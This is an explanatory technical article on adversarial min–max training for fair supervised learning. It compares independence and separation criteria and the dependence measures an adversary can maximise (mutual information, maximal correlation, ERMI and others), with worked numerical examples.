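# Min–max adversarial training for independence and separation in fair supervised learning

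## Independence, separation and the idea of training against an adversary

Supervised learning fits a model to past cases with recorded outcomes so that it can predict the outcomes of new cases, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient will be readmitted to hospital. Fair supervised learning also requires that the predictions not depend, in some specified sense, on a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. Deleting the attribute from the data rarely achieves this, because the remaining features often predict the attribute. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives the classic example of redlining, where a lender uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race or class.

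Min–max adversarial training changes how a model is trained, whereas other methods alter the data beforehand or adjust the finished model's outputs. It trains two functions together. The predictor learns the task, and the adversary learns to detect the sensitive attribute in the predictor's output. The training objective penalises the predictor for whatever the adversary detects.

### Two criteria and the gaps that measure them

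Write $X$ for the features, $A$ for the sensitive attribute, $Y$ for the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction. Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, name two key criteria of fair supervised learning, and both are statements of statistical independence:

- Independence: $\hat{Y} \perp A$. The prediction carries no information about the attribute. Other names are demographic parity and statistical parity.
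- Separation: $\hat{Y} \perp A \mid Y$. Among cases with the same true outcome, the prediction carries no information about the attribute. The other common name is equalized odds.

For a yes/no classifier, independence means that every group has the same selection rate, the share of its members who receive a positive prediction. Separation means that every group has the same true-positive rate (the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks positive) and the same false-positive rate (the share of truly negative cases that it marks positive). For a regressor, independence means that every group has the same distribution of predictions, so the share of predictions above any threshold $z$ is the same in every group. This is a much stronger condition than equal group averages.

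Real models satisfy neither criterion exactly, so developers report gaps. With two groups, the independence gap is

$$\left| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) \right|$$

and separation has two gaps of the same form, one in true-positive rates and one in false-positive rates. With more groups, the open-source toolkit Fairlearn takes the highest rate minus the lowest, and for separation it returns the larger of the two differences, according to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*. The toy data on that page show how fragile the second number can be. Eighteen cases in three groups give an independence gap of 0.25 and a separation gap of 1.0, the worst possible value. The 1.0 comes entirely from false-positive rates, and it compares a group with two truly negative cases to a group with one. Anyone who reads a separation gap should ask how many cases stand behind each rate.

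### A perfect classifier that fails one of the tests

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the base rate (the share of truly positive cases) is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. Suppose also that a classifier is always right, so that $\hat{Y} = Y$.

The perfect predictor has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 in both groups, so it satisfies separation exactly. Its selection rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so it violates independence by 0.2. When Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, they made the general observation that equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor, while demographic parity rules it out whenever $Y$ and $A$ are correlated.

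The gap of 0.2 also measures how well someone who sees only the classifier's output can guess the group, and adversarial training relies on this. The best rule is to guess group 0 after a positive prediction and group 1 after a negative one, which is right 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. McNamara and colleagues proved the general relation in terms of balanced error, the average of the guesser's error rates on the two groups. The largest independence gap that a decision computed from a given set of data can have is one minus twice the lowest balanced error that any guesser can achieve from the same data. Here the lowest balanced error is 0.4, and $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

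Closing the gap lowers accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under exact independence the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in base rates. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only through wrong predictions, so the difference is at most the group's error rate. If both groups have the same selection rate and their base rates are 0.6 and 0.4, their error rates must therefore add up to at least 0.2. With groups of equal size, the average error rate is at least 10%.

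One way to reach that minimum is to turn one in six of group 0's positive cases into rejections and one in six of group 1's negative cases into acceptances:

| Classifier | Group | Selection rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Adjusted | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

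The adjusted classifier satisfies independence and violates separation by 0.17 on both rates. (Fairlearn's guide calls equalized odds "stricter" than demographic parity. That is a mistake, since each classifier in the table passes one test and fails the other.)

The bound limits the sum of the two groups' error rates, but not how that sum is split between them. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the population, a model could have an error rate of 0.2 on that group and zero on the other, giving an overall error of 2%. A training loss that averages over people favours this solution.

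When the outcome is binary, a classifier can rarely satisfy both independence and separation. A group with base rate $p$ has selection rate $\text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$, where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Under separation both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so their selection rates differ by $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$ times the difference in base rates. Independence requires this product to be zero, which happens only if the base rates are equal or if $\text{TPR} = \text{FPR}$, in which case the classifier is useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) reach the same result in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* and give an example of the useless case. A hypothetical mortgage lender has two groups of applicants who repay at rates of 0.33 and 0.1. In each group, its classifier selects 30% of those who would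 repay and 30% of those who would not, so it meets both criteria but does no better than random selection.

### Choosing between them

So a developer usually has to choose between independence and separation, and the choice is a moral one. Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to independence. It allows a firm to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without malice when the training data contain few members of one group. Independence also rules out the perfect predictor, which they thought could hardly count as discriminatory.

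The second objection depends on the quality of the labels. If $Y$ records biased past decisions, a classifier that matches $Y$ reproduces the bias and still satisfies separation perfectly. Independence does not use $Y$. Bargh and colleagues cite this as a reason why many legal and professional frameworks adopt independence, though they want auditors to examine base rates before relying on it. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) consider a candidate rule that independence is the right demand if and only if unjust social disparities or measurement errors have caused the groups' differences in predictive features. Applying such a rule requires knowing where the differences came from, and the training set does not contain that information.

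*A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) states that the choice of metric needs a moral justification, not just a technical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry traces disagreement over metrics to unstated assumptions about what fairness requires, and notes that some scholars doubt whether any statistical measure captures fairness. Optimisation cannot settle these questions, because gradient descent will reduce whichever gap the developer writes into the objective, whether or not it is the right one.

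### Why the penalty is a maximum

One way to discourage dependence is to penalise the correlation between prediction and attribute. When both are binary, removing the correlation also removes the dependence, because their covariance is proportional to the selection-rate gap and is zero exactly when the gap is. But scores and regression outputs can depend on the attribute even when they are uncorrelated with it.

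Suppose a model gives everyone in group 0 a score of 0.5, and gives half of group 1 a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1. The average is 0.5 in both groups, so the correlation between score and group is zero, even though the score determines the group. A decision threshold of 0.7 would select nobody from group 0 and half of group 1, a gap of 0.5 in selection rates. In *Rényi Fair Inference*, Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to earlier fairness methods that only decorrelate the two variables. Pearson correlation measures only linear dependence, so it can be zero when the dependence is strong.

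Transforming the score before computing the correlation can reveal the dependence. If each score $r$ is replaced by $(r - 0.5)^2$, everyone in group 0 has the value 0, everyone in group 1 has 0.25, and the correlation with group membership is 1. This transformation suits only this example, and it could miss the dependence in another model's scores. The general solution is to search over all transformations for the largest correlation. This maximum is the maximal correlation (HGR), one of several dependence measures with this form, and it is zero if and only if the two variables are independent.

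When the measure of dependence is a maximum, in practice an adversary is trained to approximate it. The adversary is a function with adjustable parameters $\phi$, and can be anything from a small matrix to a neural network. Each setting of $\phi$ gives a lower bound on the true dependence, so a weak or half-trained adversary makes the dependence look smaller than it is. McNamara and colleagues criticised the early adversarial methods on these grounds, because the methods' fairness claims relied on one particular learner having failed to exploit the data. They added that a party interested only in accuracy has an incentive to choose a weak adversary.

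### The min–max problem

Let $\theta$ be the predictor's parameters, $L(\theta)$ its ordinary prediction loss, and $D(\theta, \phi)$ the dependence that adversary $\phi$ finds in the output of predictor $\theta$. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta \left[ L(\theta) + \beta \max_\phi D(\theta, \phi) \right]$$

The penalty weight $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. Baharlouei and colleagues write it as $\lambda$, which many other papers reserve for Lagrange multipliers. Setting $\beta = 0$ would give ordinary training. At very large $\beta$ the penalty outweighs the loss, and the best predictor is the most accurate one that shows no dependence. When the penalty is on violations of independence, the adjusted classifier in the table is such a predictor, with an average error of 10%. A constant prediction would also remove the dependence, but it would be wrong half the time in that example.

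Between those extremes, $\beta$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and dependence, but it can be hard to tune. In the running example, let $L$ be the average error and let the penalty be $\beta$ times the selection-rate gap. Shrinking the gap from 0.2 to $g$ raises the average error by at least $(0.2 - g)/2$, or half a unit of error per unit of gap removed. With $\beta$ below 0.5, the best predictor leaves the gap at 0.2; with $\beta$ above 0.5, it removes the gap completely. No weight makes a gap of 0.1 the unique optimum. If the developer squares the gap in the penalty, the optimal gap changes smoothly with $\beta$. For $\beta$ above 1.25 it is $g = 1/(4\beta)$, so a weight of 2.5 gives a gap of 0.1. Few real problems allow such a calculation, so developers find a suitable $\beta$ by trial.

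A saddle point is a pair $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$ at which the predictor cannot lower the objective by changing $\theta$ alone, and the adversary cannot raise it by changing $\phi$ alone. The surface $\theta^2 - \phi^2$ has one at the origin, where it curves up along $\theta$ and down along $\phi$, like a saddle. The natural way to look for such a point is gradient descent–ascent, in which the predictor takes a small step down the gradient of the shared objective, the adversary takes a small step up it, and the two repeat this many times.

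A Lagrange multiplier is used when the problem is instead stated as a constraint, with the developer setting a tolerance $\tau$ that the dependence must not exceed. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on this constraint. Training raises $\lambda$ while the dependence is above $\tau$ and lowers it towards zero while the dependence is below $\tau$, so the developer chooses a limit for the finished model rather than the weight itself.

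### Origin

Edwards and Storkey (2015) brought this scheme into fair classification in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. They took the training procedure from generative adversarial networks, introduced the year before, in which one network produces artificial data and another learns to distinguish it from real data. They were directly inspired by domain-adversarial training, which uses an adversary to make data from two sources indistinguishable, and they traced the underlying idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work.

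Edwards and Storkey's system has four neural networks. An encoder turns each person's record into a representation, a list of numbers. A decoder reconstructs the record from the representation, a predictor estimates the outcome from it, and an adversary estimates the sensitive attribute from it. The objective is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the prediction error and the adversary's success, measured as the negative of its log-loss. The adversary's parameters are trained to maximise this sum and all the others to minimise it, with updates alternating from one small batch of data to the next. Edwards and Storkey also proved that the selection-rate gap of a classifier on the training sample is at most the largest gap that any classifier in its class could produce from the same representation. Reducing the success of the best adversary in that class therefore lowers an upper bound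 on the gap, but training uses only the current adversary, which may not be the best.

Edwards and Storkey tested their adversarial method on census records (predicting income above $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute) and on hospital records (predicting readmission, with race as the sensitive attribute). They compared it with an earlier method that learns fair representations by clustering. They ran each method with 100 random hyperparameter settings on each of five data splits and scored it by accuracy minus $t$ times the selection-rate gap, for values of $t$ from 0 to 3. The adversarial method had the higher average score at every $t$ on both datasets, and the difference was significant for most values of $t$ on the census data and up to about $t = 2$ on the hospital data. Raising the adversary's weight relative to the prediction loss reduced the gap up to a point, then had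 little effect. They called their alternating updates a heuristic, offered no proof of convergence, and described the dynamic between the networks as unstable.

Their adversary takes the internal representation as input, which lets other people reuse the representation for new tasks. For a single task, this is more than either criterion requires. Sohn and colleagues show that applying a function to data can never raise its maximal correlation with the attribute, so a penalty on the representation is at least as severe as a penalty on the prediction computed from it, and may reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Later methods often apply the adversary to the output instead. In the current Fairlearn toolkit, the adversary receives only the prediction when the goal is independence, and both the prediction and the true outcome when the goal is separation. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* documents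 this version and warns that such models are hard to train.

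## Choosing the dependence measure the adversary maximises

Fairlearn's adversary predicts the sensitive attribute from the model's prediction, but an adversary can have other objectives. The objective determines what the penalty measures once the adversary has maximised it. For independence, the main candidates are log loss, absolute error, maximal correlation and ERMI (exponential Rényi mutual information), and each has a conditional version for separation. They differ in how hard the maximum is to find, which types of variable they apply to and how heavily they weight small groups.

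The perfect classifier from the running example is simple enough to compare them by hand. It accepts 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and the groups are the same size, so the population divides as follows:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under independence all four shares would be 0.25.

### Guessing the group by log loss

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained an adversary that receives the prediction $\hat{y}$ and outputs a probability $q_\phi(a \mid \hat{y})$ for each group $a$. Its log loss on a case is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's true group. The expected loss splits into two parts:

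$$E[-\ln q_\phi(A \mid \hat{Y})] = H(A \mid \hat{Y}) + E\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid \hat{Y}) \,\|\, q_\phi(\cdot \mid \hat{Y})\big)\right]$$

The conditional entropy $H(A \mid \hat{Y})$ is the uncertainty about the group that remains once the prediction is known. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative and is zero only if the adversary's probabilities are the true ones. The best adversary therefore outputs the actual group shares among people who receive each prediction, and its loss is $H(A \mid \hat{Y})$.

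If the adversary maximises $H(A)$ minus its loss, where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the group before seeing a prediction, the maximum is $H(A) - H(A \mid \hat{Y})$. This is by definition the mutual information between $\hat{Y}$ and $A$, which is zero only under independence. Zhang and colleagues used this to prove that the predictor satisfies independence if an optimal adversary cannot get its loss below $H(A)$. Training code can leave out $H(A)$ because it depends only on the group sizes.

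In the example, $H(A) = \ln 2 = 0.693$. The best adversary assigns group 0 a probability of 0.6 after an acceptance and 0.4 after a rejection, and its loss is 0.673. The mutual information is $H(A)$ minus this loss, or 0.020 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

That is a small number for a selection-rate gap of 0.2, and it falls quickly as the gap narrows. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that explains this. When dependence is weak, mutual information is roughly half a sum of squared correlations, which in the example is about half the squared gap. A gap of 0.05 therefore leaves only 0.00125 nats, and the adversary's loss is 0.692 instead of 0.693. Someone checking only whether the loss curve looks flat at $H(A)$ could easily overlook a gap of that size.

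The log-loss adversary is an ordinary classifier, so it is easy to build and works with any number of groups. Its main weakness is that it can miss dependence if its capacity is too limited. For example, the earlier model scores everyone in group 0 at 0.5 and splits group 1 evenly between scores of 0 and 1. If the adversary is a logistic regression on the score, its predicted probability of group 1 can only rise or only fall as the score increases. By symmetry its best slope is zero, so with equal groups its loss stays at 0.693 even though the score determines the group. A small network with a hidden layer could get the loss close to zero.

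Continuous attributes such as age are harder to handle, because a log-loss adversary would have to output a whole probability density. The adversary is usually trained to predict the attribute's value with squared error instead. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji et al., 2020) showed that such an adversary, however flexible, detects only changes in the attribute's average given the prediction. Suppose customers' ages are symmetric around 45 and an insurer's price depends only on how far a customer's age is from 45. The average age is then 45 at every price, so the adversary detects no dependence, even though the price reveals exactly how far the customer's age is from 45.

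### Absolute error, averaged within each group

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, replaced the log loss with absolute error and averaged it separately within each of two groups. If the adversary outputs $h_\phi$ between 0 and 1 as its guess of the group, their objective simplifies to

$$D(\theta, \phi) = E[h_\phi(\hat{Y}) \mid A = 1] - E[h_\phi(\hat{Y}) \mid A = 0]$$

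The best adversary outputs 1 for every prediction that is more likely in group 1 than in group 0, and 0 for the rest. The maximum is the total variation distance between the two groups' prediction distributions, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of predictions. For the perfect classifier it is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, which equals the selection-rate gap.

Madras and colleagues proved, in a bound like Edwards and Storkey's, that the maximum is at least the gap of any yes/no decision computed from the adversary's input. Any classifier $g$ can be turned into an adversary that guesses $g$ or its opposite, and the value of that adversary equals the gap of $g$, so the best adversary's value is at least that gap. Their adversary takes an internal representation as input, because they had in mind a data owner who sells representations to buyers with unknown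 aims, but the proof also holds when the input is a score.

Averaging the absolute error within each group protects small groups. If group 1 is 1% of the population and the selection rates are still 0.6 and 0.4, the maximum of the absolute-error objective remains 0.2, while mutual information falls by a factor of 25, from 0.020 to 0.0008 nats. A log-loss adversary therefore barely penalises a predictor for treating a small group differently.

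Absolute error has drawbacks in optimisation. If the adversary's last layer is a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range 0 to 1, the gradient of the absolute error contains the factor $h(1-h)$, which the gradient of log loss does not. This factor is nearly zero when the adversary is confident and wrong, so an adversary that suited an earlier version of the predictor can be slow to change. The penalty also behaves like an unsquared gap, so in the running example it has the same all-or-nothing response to the penalty weight $\beta$.

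### Maximal correlation

Maximal correlation (HGR) does not involve guessing the attribute. Its adversary searches for the most correlated pair of transformations, $f$ of the prediction and $g$ of the attribute:

$$\rho(\hat{Y}, A) = \sup_{f,g} E[f(\hat{Y})\,g(A)], \qquad E[f] = E[g] = 0, \quad E[f^2] = E[g^2] = 1$$

The constraints give both transformed variables mean zero and variance one, so the expected product is their Pearson correlation. Its maximum lies between 0 and 1. In the insurance example, Pearson correlation does not detect the dependence when age is untransformed, but replacing age with its squared distance from 45 gives a correlation of 1.

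If both variables take finitely many values, no search is necessary. Baharlouei and colleagues use a 1975 theorem by Hans Witsenhausen, which states that $\rho$ is the second-largest singular value of the matrix

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=i, A=j)}{\sqrt{P(\hat{Y}=i)\,P(A=j)}}$$

The reason is short. Store $f$ as a vector $u$ with entries $u_i = f(i)\sqrt{P(\hat{Y}=i)}$, and $g$ as a vector $v$ built in the same way. The expected product becomes $u^\top Q v$, and unit variance means that $u$ and $v$ have length one. Maximising $u^\top Q v$ over such vectors gives the largest singular value of $Q$, which is always 1 and belongs to constant functions. The mean-zero condition excludes constants, so the best remaining value is the second. For the perfect classifier,

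$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values 1 and 0.2, so the maximal correlation is 0.2.

The adversary here is the vector $v$, with one number per group. A singular value decomposition of $Q$ gives $v$ exactly and takes negligible compute because $Q$ has only a few rows and columns, though estimating $Q$ takes a pass over the training data.

With a binary attribute the adversary is simpler still. Baharlouei and colleagues proved that

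$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{P(A=0)\,P(A=1)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the lowest mean squared error with which a table $w$, holding one number per predicted label, can predict $A - \tfrac12$. The best table has a closed form, $w_i = P(A=1 \mid \hat{Y}=i) - \tfrac12$. In the example $w$ is $-0.1$ for accepted people and $+0.1$ for rejected people, $\gamma$ is 0.24, and $\rho^2 = 1 - 0.24/0.25 = 0.04$. In regression terms, $\rho^2$ is the share of the variance in group membership that the prediction explains. Squared error is enough in this case because any function of a binary variable is a linear one, so transforming the attribute gains nothing.

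Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to continuous variables in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, using two neural networks. One computes $f$ from the prediction and the other computes $g$ from the attribute. For each batch, the method enforces the constraints by subtracting the mean of each network's outputs and dividing by their standard deviation. It then takes a gradient step to increase the average product of the standardised outputs, differentiating through the batch means and standard deviations as well. Because two networks of fixed size cannot represent every function, the estimate is a lower bound on the maximal correlation of the training data.

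Grari, Ruf and colleagues tested the estimator on 500 pairs of numbers generated from relationships with zero linear correlation and, before they added noise, a true maximal correlation of 1. The networks recovered this value even when the relationship jumped or oscillated rapidly, whereas two older estimators, based on kernel density estimates and random projections, had difficulty with such relationships. With noise added, the networks again gave the highest estimates, which Grari, Ruf and colleagues took to be the most accurate. This conclusion would follow if a lower bound on the sample's maximal correlation were also a lower bound on the population's, but on a finite sample it need not be.

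Another limitation of maximal correlation, when there are more than two groups, is that it measures only the strongest pattern of dependence. The penalty's gradient therefore does nothing to reduce weaker patterns until one of them becomes the strongest. Lee and colleagues criticise single-correlation penalties for this and use several singular values instead.

### ERMI and its quadratic adversary

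ERMI adds up all the patterns. It is the chi-square divergence between the joint distribution of prediction and attribute and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{ERMI} = \sum_{j,r} \frac{P(\hat{Y}=j, A=r)^2}{P(\hat{Y}=j)\,P(A=r)} - 1$$

Each term of the sum is a squared entry of $Q$, so the total is the sum of the squared singular values. Subtracting 1 removes the trivial singular value. For the perfect classifier, the sum is $2 \times 0.36 + 2 \times 0.16 = 1.04$, so ERMI is 0.04.

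Although the formula is simple, an adversary is useful because large models train on small batches, and the formula divides by a label frequency that a small batch estimates badly. In a batch of one person, the formula gives zero whatever the model does. With yes/no predictions, two groups and batches of 32, a perfectly fair classifier would have an average ERMI of about 0.03 through chance alone, nearly as high as that of the unfair classifier in the example.

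Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2022), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, removed the division by writing ERMI as a maximum over a matrix $W$ with one row per group and one column per label:

$$\mathrm{ERMI} = \max_W \left\{ -\mathrm{Tr}(W P_{\hat{y}} W^\top) + 2\,\mathrm{Tr}(W P_{\hat{y},a} P_a^{-1/2}) - 1 \right\}$$

Here $P_{\hat{y}}$ and $P_a$ are diagonal matrices of label and group frequencies, and $P_{\hat{y},a}$ holds the joint frequencies. Written entry by entry, the expression in braces is

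$$\sum_{r,j} \left[ -P(\hat{Y}=j)\,W_{rj}^2 + \frac{2\,P(\hat{Y}=j, A=r)}{\sqrt{P(A=r)}}\,W_{rj} \right] - 1$$

Each entry of $W$ contributes a parabola that opens downwards as long as the model assigns label $j$ some probability. The expression is therefore concave in $W$ and has a single peak, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. The parabola flattens as a label becomes rare, so the convergence theorems assume that no label's frequency approaches zero.

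Setting the slope to zero gives the best adversary:

$$W_{rj} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=j, A=r)}{P(\hat{Y}=j)\sqrt{P(A=r)}}$$

In the example, the entries of $W$ are $0.3/(0.5 \times 0.707) = 0.849$ for the two common combinations (accepted in group 0, rejected in group 1) and $0.2/(0.5 \times 0.707) = 0.566$ for the other two. Dividing them by $\sqrt{0.5}$ gives 1.2 and 0.8, the ratios of each combination's frequency to its frequency under independence. Substituting the entries back into the objective gives $0.5 \times 2.08 - 1 = 0.04$, as it should.

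For a fixed $W$, the objective is a plain average over people, apart from the group frequencies in $P_a$, which the program computes once from the full training set. The gradient from a batch of any size is therefore correct on average. Lowy and colleagues start from $W = 0$, where the objective equals $-1$, so a negative value early in training is a sign that the adversary is untrained and can't be used to judge fairness.

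For two jointly continuous variables, Grari, Ruf and colleagues estimated the chi-square divergence with a single network $V$, using another formula of the same kind:

$$\chi^2(P, R) = \sup_V \; E_P[V] - E_R\left[V + \tfrac14 V^2\right]$$

$P$ is the joint distribution and $R$ is the product of the marginals. They simulated $R$ by pairing predictions with attribute values drawn separately. They warned that the divergence may over-penalise strong dependence. For two normally distributed variables with correlation $r$, it equals $r^2/(1-r^2)$, which is 0.042 at $r = 0.2$ but 4.3 at $r = 0.9$. It is infinite when one continuous variable determines the other.

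### How the four compare

The table compares the perfect classifier with the uncorrelated score from the logistic-regression example. The groups are equal in size, and every adversary has reached its maximum.

| Adversary's objective | What it measures | Perfect classifier | Uncorrelated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Mutual information | 0.020 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Absolute error | Total variation distance | 0.2 | 1 |
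| Correlation of $f$ and $g$ | Maximal correlation | 0.2 | 1 |
| Quadratic in $W$ | ERMI | 0.04 | 1 |

Squared maximal correlation never exceeds ERMI, and the two are equal when there are two groups. Sohn and colleagues state the inequality with the square. Lowy and colleagues write that maximal correlation itself is at most ERMI, which is false in the first column, where maximal correlation is 0.2 and ERMI is 0.04. The error matters when reading a training report, because an ERMI of 0.01 sounds negligible but allows a maximal correlation of 0.1.

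A penalty weight tuned for one dependence measure does not generally carry over to another. In the running example, ERMI equals the squared gap along the path of best predictors, so a weight of 2.5 leaves a gap of 0.1, as it did for the squared gap. Mutual information is half as large, so it needs a weight of about 5 to leave the same gap.

Like the log-loss adversary, ERMI and maximal correlation are insensitive to small groups. If group 1 makes up 1% of the population and the two groups' selection rates are 0.6 and 0.4, ERMI is 0.0016 and maximal correlation is 0.04. Lowy and colleagues proved that each group's selection rate differs from the overall rate by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{ERMI}}$ divided by the smallest group's share of the population. The bound is about 4 here, which is uninformative because two rates cannot differ by more than 1.

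Baharlouei and colleagues and Lowy and colleagues make their discrete formulas differentiable by treating the label as a random draw, so a person with a score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of an acceptance and 0.3 of a rejection. For a yes/no classifier, $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A)$ then becomes the group's average score. The uncorrelated score has the same average in both groups, so both penalties are zero, whatever gap a threshold would produce. The formulas are correct for a system that makes random decisions with these probabilities, but most systems apply a threshold, and for them a zero penalty guarantees only equal average scores. To detect other differences between the groups' scores, the adversary has to receive the score itself, as the log-loss, absolute-error and two-network adversaries can.

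### Why an unrestricted adversary overfits

All these measures describe distributions, but training uses a finite sample. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, explain that unrestricted transformations can overfit that sample. If 1,000 people have 1,000 different scores, generated at random with no connection to the attribute, a function $f$ can map each score to the attribute value of the person who has it. On this sample, $f(\hat{Y})$ and $A$ are identical, so the maximal correlation is 1, although the true value is 0.

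The same function would give a log-loss adversary a loss of zero and an absolute-error adversary a perfect value of 1. Unlike a weak adversary, an overly flexible one therefore overestimates dependence on a small sample, and the predictor gives up accuracy to remove patterns that exist only in the training data. Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues proved that, with a suitable choice of networks, the two-network estimate converges to the true maximal correlation as the sample grows. The theorem does not establish how large a network a particular sample can support.

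Giuliani and Lombardi restrict both transformations to polynomials. The user chooses a degree for each, $h$ for the prediction and $k$ for the attribute, and the measure is the largest Pearson correlation between

$$u_1 \hat{y} + u_2 \hat{y}^2 + \dots + u_h \hat{y}^h \quad \text{and} \quad v_1 a + v_2 a^2 + \dots + v_k a^k$$

over all coefficients $u$ and $v$. They rewrite this as a least-squares problem, which is to bring the two polynomials as close together as possible while the second keeps a variance of 1, and solve it with a standard numerical optimiser. Raising either degree can only raise the result. On three benchmark datasets the gains had mostly ended by degree 3.

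A binary attribute coded as 0 or 1 does not change when raised to a power, so it needs only degree 1. A value of zero for the measure then means that the two groups' scores agree in their first $h$ moments (the averages of $\hat{y}$, $\hat{y}^2$ and so on). Degree 2 in the score is enough to detect that the uncorrelated score depends on the attribute. But a value of zero does not prove independence, because two distributions can share their first five moments and still differ.

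The faster variant fixes one of the two degrees at 1, solves an ordinary least-squares problem in each direction and keeps the larger correlation. It ran nearly a hundred times faster than the general optimiser. It can detect dependence when one variable is roughly a function of the other, but it failed on points scattered around a circle, where neither is.

Both versions are deterministic. Giuliani and Lombardi ran the estimators on the same data with 30 random seeds. The polynomial measure gave the same answer each time, while the two-network estimate fluctuated strongly. This matters to an auditor who wants to reproduce a reported figure. The networks also overestimated the correlation on noisy circular data, and the transformations they had learned did not generalise to new points from the same distribution. The polynomials failed on $y = \sin(x^2)$, which oscillates too fast for degree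 5.

The choice of measure also affects training time and overfitting. On a laptop without a graphics processor, Giuliani and Lombardi trained a network on US census data in 32 seconds with no penalty, 38 with the fast polynomial variant, 70 with the full one and 88 with the pair of networks. On a dataset of about 2,000 communities, training with the pair of networks reduced that measure to 0.30 on the training data, but it was 0.46 on held-out data. With the full polynomial measure, the values were 0.28 and 0.37, so restricting the functions reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it.

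### Measures that need no adversary

Some dependence measures can be computed directly from a batch with a formula, without an inner maximisation. Training is then ordinary gradient descent, and there is no need to check whether the adversary was strong enough.

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, penalise distance covariance. The method computes the distance between every pair of people's predictions and the distance between their attribute values. It then subtracts row and column averages from both tables of distances, adds back the overall average, and takes the mean product of matching entries:

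$$\mathcal{V}_n^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{k,l} \tilde{D}^{\hat{y}}_{kl}\, \tilde{D}^{a}_{kl}$$

The population version is zero if and only if the variables are independent. It is 0.01 for the perfect classifier and 0.0625 for the uncorrelated score. Huang and Liu argue that its only error is statistical and shrinks with more data, whereas an estimate of maximal correlation also depends on which functions the adversary can represent. The argument is sound for large samples, but the estimate is never negative, so on a small batch chance alone makes it positive even for a fair model.

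The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) has the same structure, with a kernel (a function that rates how similar two values are) in place of the distance. With simple kernels, HSIC can be zero even when the dependence is strong, and Baharlouei and colleagues object to it for this reason. They acknowledge that universal kernels avoid the problem but require more computation. They also point out that HSIC has no fixed scale, which makes its values hard to interpret.

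A recent addition is the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. It compares the distributions $p$ and $q$ of predictions in two groups:

$$D_{CS}(p; q) = -\ln \frac{\left(\int p\,q\right)^2}{\int p^2 \int q^2}$$

The value is zero only if the distributions are equal. With sums in place of integrals, the perfect classifier has a value of $2\ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.16$. To estimate the value from a batch, the program averages a kernel over pairs within group 0, pairs within group 1 and pairs across the groups. It then adds the logarithms of the first two averages and subtracts twice the logarithm of the third.

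Liu and colleagues recommend the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence partly because, for normal distributions, it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so they call it tighter. This is a weak argument for using it as a penalty, because the inequality guarantees only that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence implies a small Cauchy–Schwarz divergence. A developer who has reduced the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence would need the reverse guarantee.

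A method without an adversary still requires choosing which differences count. A kernel's bandwidth, the distance over which two scores still count as similar, plays much the same role as an adversary's size. If the bandwidth is too wide, the kernel blurs real differences, and if it is too narrow, the kernel responds to noise. The computation grows with the square of the batch size. Comparing groups within a batch also requires enough members of each, and a group that makes up 1% of the population has on average one or two members in a batch of 128. *Fair Supervised Learning with A Simple Random Sampler of Sensitive Attributes* (2023) points out that methods that match distributions between groups usually require a discrete attribute, while maximal correlation accepts any type.

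For a classifier with a few discrete groups, ERMI is the most practical starting point, provided that someone also compares the groups' rates at the threshold the system will use. Other combinations of attribute and output call for other measures:

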